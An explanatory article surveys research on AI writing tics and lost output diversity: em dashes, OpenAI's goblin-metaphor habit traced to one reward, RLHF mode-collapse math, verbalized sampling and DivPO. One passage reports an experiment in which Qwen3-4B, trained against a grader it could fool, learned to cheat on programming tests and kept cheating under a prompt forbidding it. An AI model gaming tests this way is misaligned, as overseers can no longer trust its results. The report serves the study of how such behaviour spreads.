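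Freeburg argues that models pick up the em dash habit in pretraining from Markdown, a simple notation for formatting web text in which dashes mark divisions and list items, and that tuning then strengthens or weakens it. The evidence is better for the effect of tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in about 8,000 words and the tuned version wrote none, so tuning removed the habit in that case. Freeburg also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. Tuning can also create a habit nobody wanted, such as GPT-5's goblin metaphors.

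Telling a model to avoid a pattern doesn't always work as well as tuning it to do so. When explicitly told to avoid em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none.

As em dashes declined in OpenAI's models, "rather than" became far more common. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of research papers from 2019 and had them write the full papers. The table shows uses per 1,000 words. The Claude figures come from a smaller set of the same papers.

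| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" slightly less often than the scientists, while GPT-6 Sol used it 18 times as often. The phrase's rate in real papers from the field rose about sevenfold between 2019 and 2026. The only figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that Zamaraeva and colleagues cite. Graphite found that Astra uses a broader group of such phrases, including "not just" and "does not", about 12 times as often as people do in web articles.

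Reducing one contrast pattern may not remove the underlying tendency to write contrasts. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers in response to a critical review, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. The model seldom swapped one for the other within the same sentence, so most of the new "X, not Y" contrasts came from elsewhere in the revision.

Overused words have changed in a similar way. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that words a 2024 GPT model overused, such as the Korean for "emphasize" and "explore", are becoming less common, while words typical of 2026 models are still spreading. A list of telltale words from 2024 would therefore miss much of the AI-assisted writing of 2026.

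Public evidence about AI writing habits also lags behind the models. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that em dashes have become more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that they became more common in press releases from the US Congress between 2021 and 2025. A reader who learned to spot AI writing from those texts would look for a mark that GPT-5.4 hardly uses. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so nobody may have measured those models' worst tics yet.

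## Goblins in GPT-5: a verbal habit traced to one reward

When OpenAI's models started to mention goblins, *Where the goblins came from*, published by the company on April 29, 2026, traced the habit to a reward for one optional ChatGPT personality. OpenAI could examine its own training to find the cause, whereas outside researchers can count a verbal tic but usually have to guess which part of the training produced it.

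The goblins mostly appeared in metaphors. For example, a model might describe a software bug as a little goblin living in the code.

### Following the goblins to a reward

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. In its post, OpenAI doesn't report how common the words were before the launch. An increase from four answers in a million to eleven, for example, would also be 175 percent, but hardly anyone would notice it.

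People did notice the habit with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo reports complaints that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that mentions of the creatures were especially common in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Selecting it added a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed it to undercut pretension with playful language.

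The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Its prompt explains part of the difference, and people who choose Nerdy may also talk about fantasy games more often. But neither explains why mentions of goblins increased from one release to the next.

OpenAI therefore suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

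This figure shows how often the reward favored creatures, but not by how much. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits the figure is 21, of which 16 would have favored creatures. If the reward had no preference, 16 or more of 21 datasets would favor creatures a little over 1 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it becomes more plausible if OpenAI checked dozens of rewards and reported the one that stood out.

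### What kind of reward it was

OpenAI says only that it designed the reward to encourage the Nerdy personality. The scores may have come from a language model that compared each answer with a description of the personality, much as a language model scores chat answers in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Or they may have come from a reward model trained on people's judgments of nerdiness. The post doesn't describe people rating answers and choosing the ones with goblins.

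Some accounts attribute the goblins to human feedback. *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) quotes Northeastern University professor Christoph Riedl, who explains them through feedback from users. Shortly before OpenAI published its findings, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters "must have been really into it" and that training exaggerated their taste. He was right that training had amplified a stylistic trick, but OpenAI's account doesn't confirm his guess about the raters.

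The company doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures. A goblin may be an easy sign of playfulness. It is small, undignified and a little ridiculous, so mentioning one undercuts pretension in a single word. Programmers also have a long tradition of such creatures, so a judge looking for nerdy writing could easily count a gremlin in a response's favor. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post about the habit, quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system collects the characters that the user types.

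The audit also doesn't prove that the word itself earned the higher score. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answers and scoring them again.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also became more common in answers written without it. This can happen because the personalities are the same model given different prompts. Training changes the weights they share, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after other prompts.

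To check for this, the researchers counted mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without the prompt. OpenAI reports that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. That can still leave a large gap. If "goblin" appeared in 1 percent of Nerdy answers and 0.01 percent of the others, a tenfold increase in both would bring the rates to 10 percent and 0.1 percent.

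In the released models, however, even the relative increases differed greatly. Northeastern Global News reproduces an OpenAI chart comparing goblin mentions in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Cynical | +453% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Professional, Efficient | little change or a slight fall |

Goblin mentions became about 40 times as common under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6 times as common under the default one. OpenAI doesn't explain why this gap is so large when growth during training was nearly equal. The chart compares two released models in conversations with real users, so other differences between the models could have affected the figures. It still suggests that the habit stayed mostly within the playful personalities but spread somewhat to the others.

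OpenAI also describes a second route, in which a model's own answers become training examples:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a particular verbal tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the new answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the tic.

At the fourth step, a developer might include an answer in the training data because it explains black holes well, and the model would learn to reproduce the answer's goblin reference along with its explanation. If the example no longer includes the Nerdy prompt, the model also learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers.

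OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This supports the fourth step, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the examples came from reinforcement learning or how often earlier SFT data contained the same words, so the size of the loop's effect is unknown.

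### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Most of that drop could have happened without any change to the model. If Nerdy produced two thirds of the mentions, and its users switched to personalities that mention goblins at the average rate for the rest of ChatGPT, the total would fall by about 66 percent.

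OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an article in The Decoder, reports that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

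Riedl told Northeastern Global News that companies commit a whole data center to training a model for months and have little influence over the process once it starts. They may not discover an unwanted habit until the end.

In Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo, the prompt also instructed the model, just before this line, to avoid stock contrasts with "rather than" and "X, not Y", so OpenAI was using instructions to suppress at least two kinds of tic. Engadget recounts in *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* that the goblin line attracted public attention before OpenAI explained it. OpenAI's post includes a command that users can run to remove the line.

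If the reward and the examples caused the habit, later models should mention goblins less, but there seems to be no public count that would confirm this. In a review that covers material up to October 1, 2026, Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's note on the writing style of GPT-6 Sol and Luna gives goals and selected examples, but no general rate for verbal tics.

### Goblins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and at least one user's chat history suggests it did. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that "gremlin" appears in the blogger's own chats in November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o. "Goblin" first appears in March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o. These dates rule out the theory that the models learned "goblin" from a later blog post calling GPT-5 a "research goblin".

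Ace Linguist suggests the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins. OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on data from both sites, but the blogger acknowledges the connection is speculative. One person's chats can't show how common the words were among all users.

OpenAI argued that if a general internet trend were the cause, mentions of goblins would have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The blogger andreea replies in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that internet culture could still have supplied the vocabulary. The two explanations are compatible, because reinforcement learning can only reward words that the model already sometimes writes. The model may have picked up the word from social media in pretraining, and the Nerdy reward may then have made it common.

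### Testing the explanation from outside

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested for the habit just before OpenAI explained it, and mostly failed to find it. Five GPT models with no system prompt mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G. The piece took this as evidence against RLHF as the cause.

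But these prompts were a poor test of a habit that mostly affected metaphors in playful conversation. Ace Linguist saw the creatures in casual chats and never in Codex. One commenter on the other post asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor and told it that the goblins were welcome, and they then appeared every other turn. Arena, which lets the public compare chat models, also said that GPT models had used these words increasingly often in its own traffic. Arena had given the models no instruction against creatures, so its data is independent evidence that the habit was real.

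The cause is harder for outsiders to confirm. OpenAI could inspect its rewards and training data, which gives its account a big advantage over guesses based on finished models. But it has not published the most convincing test, which would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward and count mentions of goblins in their ordinary chats. GPT-5.5 can't replace this test because its training began before OpenAI had found the reward, so the reward's effect can't be separated from that of reused answers.

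In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on how such habits spread, using small open models. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested it under others. Their prompts included the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. One experiment compared models that learned the habit under a persona prompt, with no system prompt, or in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with one. The figures are averages over three persona prompts.

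| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under a persona hardly affected other conversations. But when the model already mentioned goblins in ordinary chats, further training under the persona raised the rate in those chats from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. The early goblins in GPT-4o may therefore matter to OpenAI's explanation, because an existing habit could have made it easier for the Nerdy reward to affect the whole model. The comparison is loose, since GPT-4o must have mentioned goblins far less often than 46 percent of the time.

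OpenAI's models learned from rewards as well as examples. Zhao and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning would spread a different behavior, cheating on programming tests. They trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer, with a grader that the model could fool. After training, it cheated on 50 percent of problems under that prompt and on 42 to 55 percent under three others, one of which told it not to cheat. A behavior rewarded under one prompt can therefore spread widely even if no one reuses the model's answers, as OpenAI says it did with the goblin answers.

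The researchers also limited the spread by adding a KL penalty that discouraged changes to the model's answers when it had no system prompt. For Qwen3-4B trained to mention goblins as "a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent. The rate under the training prompt stayed high, at 61 percent.

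## Why raters' taste for familiar text narrows the output

Preference tuning can make a chat model almost always produce what only a small majority of raters prefer. If raters lean even slightly toward familiar text, the tuned model may end up writing little else. This preference can be much weaker than the one in OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality, which favored mentions of goblins in about three quarters of the datasets.

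### A 60 percent majority

Suppose a model is equally likely to tell either of two jokes, and 60 percent of raters prefer the first. The odds in its favor are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.405. The formula for the RLHF optimum divides this difference by β and exponentiates it. With β at 0.1, the odds become

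$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln 1.5}{0.1}\right) = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

The tuned model therefore outputs the first joke about 98 percent of the time. Users will get the other joke about once in 59 requests, even though four in ten raters preferred it.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a general version of this result. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to its only rival, the optimum gives y a probability proportional to

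$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the preferred answer appears at the optimum if both answers start out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
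| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

With β at 1, the output matches the raters' split. Developers rarely want that, since an answer that 95 percent of raters reject would still appear 5 percent of the time. Some disagreement is also noise. In the dialogue data that Slocum and colleagues trained on, raters disagreed with each other 37 percent of the time, and siding with the majority helps if the minority votes are mistakes. But the formula treats mistakes and real differences in taste, such as in humor, the same way.

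The same paper argues that tuning would make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people have no strong preference between them. Tuning would preserve an exact tie, as the first row of the table shows, but exact ties are unlikely in practice because reward models add errors. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models rank answers less reliably when people like the answers about equally.

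### When both answers earn the same reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that narrowing is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so it would occur even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

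Lowering β can favor a rarer answer over a common one if the rarer answer has a higher reward. Suppose a common answer has a reward of 0.75, and one that starts out only 15 percent as likely has a reward of 1. With β at 1, the common answer still gets 84 percent of the probability the two share. They are equally likely when β is about 0.13, and at 0.05 the rarer answer gets 96 percent. So β mainly determines which of the two dominates, and both remain common only within a fairly narrow range of β.

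GX-Chen and colleagues show that the KL penalty can lead to a varied or a narrow optimum in either direction. Its direction matters less than its strength, the rewards and the reference model's probabilities. Some researchers had hoped to keep more variety by reversing the penalty, so that it applies when the model drops answers that the reference model gives.

In RLVR, correct answers usually earn equal rewards, so the optimal policy keeps their original ratio whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. This training therefore can't restore variety that an earlier stage removed.

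The team tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format, and anything else earned nothing. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. In most runs that number was 1, which the model had produced more often from the start.

The formula predicts that the preference for 1 would persist, but not that the other number would vanish or that any run would settle on 2. Some of the collapse must therefore come from how training proceeds rather than from the optimum itself.

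Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible mechanism. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, so a common answer gets rewarded more often than a rare one that is just as good. Let p be the probability of an answer and a its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. In an idealized version of training, the ratio between answers i and j changes as

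$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose the model answers "1" 50 percent of the time, answers "2" 30 percent of the time and botches the format the other 20 percent. The average reward is 0.8, so both answers have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying by their probabilities gives 0.10 for "1" and 0.06 for "2". The probability of "1" therefore rises more, which strengthens the next push toward it.

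Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting collapse as inevitable and exponential. It would be slower in this example, because the advantage shrinks toward zero as the botched answers disappear. The equation also describes training on reward alone. A KL penalty pulls the two numbers back toward their original ratio. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no such penalty, so the mechanism could matter there. It can't explain narrowing at a DPO stage, where the model doesn't generate answers as it trains.

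### Do raters favor familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically prefer typical text, and that the amplification therefore consistently favors such text. They call this preference typicality bias. The idea comes from psychology, where studies have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

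To measure familiarity, the team used the probability that a base model gives to a text, since a base model learns what text usually looks like. They then wrote the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

plus a noise term that makes no difference to the result. The first part is how good the answer really is. The second adds a bonus for familiar text, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is zero, raters don't care about familiarity.

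The team estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer that was more probable under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07.

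When two answers differed in familiarity by one standard deviation, raters chose the more familiar one about 59 percent of the time. That is close to the 60 percent majority in the joke example, so this preference is large enough to matter.

It is less clear that raters prefer familiarity itself. Two answers can be equally correct, but one may be clumsy, badly organized or full of typos. A base model will probably give that answer a lower probability, and raters will have good reason to find it less helpful. A better test would compare answers matched on writing quality as well as correctness. For stories, that would mean comparing an ordinary plot with a strange one told equally well.

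The team also tested five base models on four other preference datasets and found that the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54 to 62 percent of pairs. These figures don't control for quality. GPT-4 judged the answers in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so a lean toward probable text isn't limited to human raters. This matters for models like Olmo 3, whose preference pairs came from other models.

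### Three jokes and a power of 6.7

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum shows what the bonus does. The exponential of (α/β) log π_ref is π_ref raised to the power α/β, which combines with the π_ref already in the formula. Leaving out the x and y for brevity, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^* \propto e^{\,r_{\text{true}}/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the first factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's distribution raised to a power greater than 1. This shifts probability from rare answers to common ones, much like lowering the temperature, but it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens.

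A base model might tell three equally good jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, which raises the first joke's share to about 97 percent and lowers the others to about 3 and 0.2 percent.

This example is only illustrative, because real values of β vary and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a 20-token joke, the average is a twentieth of the total, so if the estimated α applies to the average, the power is only 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 20), or about 1.3.

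| Calculation | Power | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| α applied to the whole joke, β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |
| α applied to the per-token average, β = 0.1 | 1.3 | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| α applied to the per-token average, β = 0.01 | 3.9 | 86% | 12% | 3% |

The third row shows hardly any collapse, and the effect would be even smaller for longer answers. A positive α always pushes toward typical answers, but the measured value doesn't establish that the push is strong enough to cause the repetition users see.

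The theory also predicts that a tuned model will settle on the answer its base model already favored. That prediction fits ChatGPT's jokes, which were already popular on the web. It doesn't fit the random numbers, where tuned models often settled on a different number from their base models. Nor does it fit the lighthouse keepers' names. Elias and Elara are rare in published novels and in OLMo's pretraining data, so raters wouldn't have favored them out of a taste for ordinary fiction.

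Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of reference model. Zhang and colleagues use the base model, but the KL penalty normally measures divergence from the SFT model. If SFT on another chat model's stories has already made the name Elara likely, preference tuning can make it even more likely. The typicality bonus would then explain some of the narrowing, but the initial preference for Elara would come from SFT.

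### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The same paper proposes a remedy that needs no training. The paper assumes that a tuned model always gives its most likely reply. If a user asks for one joke about coffee, that reply is the most typical coffee joke, but if the user asks for five, it is a list, which has to contain different jokes.

Verbalized sampling also has the model give a probability with each answer. The authors argue that the most likely reply then approximates the range of answers the model learned in pretraining. Their standard prompt is a request for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with its probability. A variant is limited to responses with a probability below 0.10.

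The researchers could check the stated probabilities for one simple request, naming a US state. Averaged over ten trials, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities were close to how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset. When the researchers asked for one state at a time, the model kept naming states like California and Texas. There is nothing comparable to check a story's probability against. A model that labels its plot "0.08" probably hasn't calculated anything, and the number may mainly prompt it to be less obvious.

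The paper's story example begins with the words "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, the model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, its stories were about an email from a childhood friend who is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

The team collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes to measure the effect. Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly, measured by the distance between embeddings. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

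| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for an ordinary list gave more than 90 percent of the improvement. For stories, the list made almost no difference, and nearly all the improvement came from asking for probabilities. A user who wants a few different jokes can therefore just ask for five at once.

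The extra variety is useful only if the stories and poems stay good. A language model judged the poems to be about as good as before, although smaller models wrote somewhat worse when they had to follow the more complicated prompt. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The method takes more computation, since the model has to write five answers even if the user wants one.

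Some evidence suggests that the added variety resembles the variety among people. The researchers had models play the person being persuaded in conversations about donating to charity, then compared the simulated donations with the amounts real participants gave. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations were closer to the real ones, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model the team had trained on the real conversations.

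### How much variety comes back

The team also measured the diversity of Tülu 3 70B's poems across its training stages. The base model scored 45.4 percent. When prompted for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed around 30 percent at every stage.

After DPO, verbalized sampling yields 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8 percent for direct requests. The paper describes this as recovering 66.8 percent, but direct requests had already kept some diversity, so verbalized sampling recovered only a little over half of what was lost. Losing some of the rest may not matter, since base models also produce junk that counts as diverse.

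*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers. Verbalized sampling did about as well or worse, so the paper left it out of the main experiments. The table shows what percentage of the possible answers to simple questions each method covered when the model could give up to 100 answers.

| Model and prompt version | All answers | All answers with probabilities |
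|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, the study's own prompt | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, the study's own prompt | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the other. The original verbalized sampling prompt, the system version with probabilities, did worse than the study's plain request for both models. For GPT-4o the gap was 15 points. But these questions have short answers that a model can list, much like the joke task, where a list was already enough, so the result is weak evidence about stories.

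Other researchers argue that the loss of variety is in the model's weights. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3 and concluded that changes at inference time, when the model is in use, can't solve the problem alone. They based this on finding that making the Think models answer without reasoning first didn't restore variety. But their conclusion also covers methods they didn't test, such as verbalized sampling and asking for lists.

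The two claims also conflict less than they seem to. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a new prompt produces more variety, the weights must still contain that variety, even if they make it unlikely in reply to an ordinary request.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) gives better evidence that prompting doesn't recover all the variety lost in tuning. It compares tuned models with versions in which some layers were replaced by the original pretrained ones, using the same verbalized sampling prompt on both. In all three model families tested, the partly restored model gave more varied answers to open-ended questions, and most of its answers were still correct. Tuning had therefore changed those layers in a way the prompt couldn't make up for.

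Verbalized sampling can also look better or worse depending on whether the model itself makes the final choice. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to draw single outcomes from distributions described in the prompt. For five of six common types of distribution, the model could nearly always name the type and its parameters. But when a coin was supposed to land on heads 0.5 percent of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent.

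The best method tested without further training removed only 19 percent of the error, and larger models did no better. This is consistent with Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could state probabilities accurately but failed to sample from them. A program can avoid the problem by making the draw itself from the stated probabilities, but a better description doesn't help much when the model has to make the draw.

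### When a model can't follow the other side

Every prompting remedy depends on the model changing its behavior when the prompt changes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) shows that tuning can damage this ability too.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. For example, a question might ask whether to accept a job abroad or stay close to aging parents, with one answer expressing individualism and the other collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, one copy toward each side, and saved versions of each model during training.

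As expected, the models soon chose the trained side by default. With SFT, they did so on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. They also did so on questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training.

Before training, the models could usually follow whichever value the prompt explicitly told them to. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained value regardless of the instruction, which was the less expected result. DPO and RLHF had the same effect as SFT, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse.

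A model might ignore an instruction because it refuses or because it no longer understands what the instruction requires. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given value. The models' ability to identify that answer declined at a similar rate to their ability to follow instructions. On most questions where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to identify the answer that expressed the value, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

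The loss was easy to reverse. The researchers briefly trained Llama models that had almost completely lost both abilities on the recognition questions. The models then scored above 90 percent on new questions testing each ability, while mostly keeping their trained defaults. The prompts for the two tasks were worded alike, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the format. Still, a few updates could hardly have taught a model what collectivism is, which suggests that the earlier training had blocked the knowledge without erasing it.

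The format of the question also mattered. Some models that could no longer pick the opposing answer from two options could still argue for it in their own words, but they lost that ability too after more training.

This doesn't contradict the verbalized sampling results, because the two teams tested different things. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the answers were in lists written by ordinary chat models. Dierking and colleagues measured whether models obeyed a specific instruction after training that always rewarded the same side. They say their setup isn't meant to represent the models people use. A commercial chat model learns many values at once, and much of its training rewards following instructions.

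The two results suggest a limit to prompting. If preference tuning is mild or mixed, a different request can still bring out answers the model doesn't give by default, but if tuning pushes hard enough in one direction, such requests may stop working. Tülu 3 is an example of the first case, since verbalized sampling gave about the same variety after DPO as before. Nobody has yet tried verbalized sampling on the one-sided models at successive points in training, which would show whether they lose variety in their lists along with the ability to take the other side.

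## What happens when the tuning is changed

Prompting can only draw on the variety that tuning has left in a model. Researchers have also changed the tuning itself, which tests the suspected causes more directly. If variety returns when they remove a suspected cause, that is good evidence that it contributed to the narrowing. An increase in variety after adding a reward for unusual answers is weaker evidence, because such a reward would probably increase variety whatever had caused the narrowing.

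### Rare winners and common losers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept DPO's loss function and changed only how they chose the answer pairs. Usually, the model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the best becomes the winner and the worst becomes the loser. Their method, DivPO, instead uses a rare good answer as the winner and a common bad one as the loser.

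Suppose the prompt asks for the name of a village in a fantasy novel, and the model writes four candidates:

| Candidate | Reward | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Willowbrook | 10 | 50% |
| Saltmere | 9 | 2% |
| Fantasyville | 3 | 10% |
| Xzzrk | 2 | 1% |

DivPO then goes through these steps:

1. Find the range of the rewards. Here they run from 2 to 10, a range of 8.
2. Choose a threshold ρ, say 30 percent of the range, or 2.4 points.
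3. Put the answers within 2.4 points of the best into the pool of possible winners (Willowbrook and Saltmere), and those within 2.4 points of the worst into the pool of possible losers (Fantasyville and Xzzrk).
4. Pick the least probable answer from the first pool, Saltmere, as the winner.
5. Pick the most probable answer from the second pool, Fantasyville, as the loser.
6. Train on this pair with the usual DPO loss.

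Ordinary DPO would have trained the model to prefer Willowbrook to Xzzrk, reinforcing a name that it already gives half the time. DivPO picks the same pair when ρ is zero. Raising ρ allows rarer names to be chosen as the preferred response, but also worse ones.

The team first had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and 0 otherwise. From 10,000 answers, they divided the number of different values for each attribute by the number of valid answers, then averaged the three results. "Fresh pairs" means the model wrote new answers during training.

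| Version | Different values | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO, fresh pairs | 54.1% | 99.8% |

GPT-4o reached only 1.2 percent. A separate reward model gave all the trained versions about the same quality score. The original Llama's variety is somewhat overstated, because fewer than half of its answers were counted and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

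The DPO results are more informative about the cause than the DivPO results. The reward didn't favor any name over another, and no rater was involved, yet DPO with fresh pairs greatly reduced variety. GX-Chen's team saw the same thing when it rewarded a model equally for answering 1 or 2. Narrowing therefore doesn't require a preference for familiar text. The collapse may be unusually severe here because the training repeated a single prompt.

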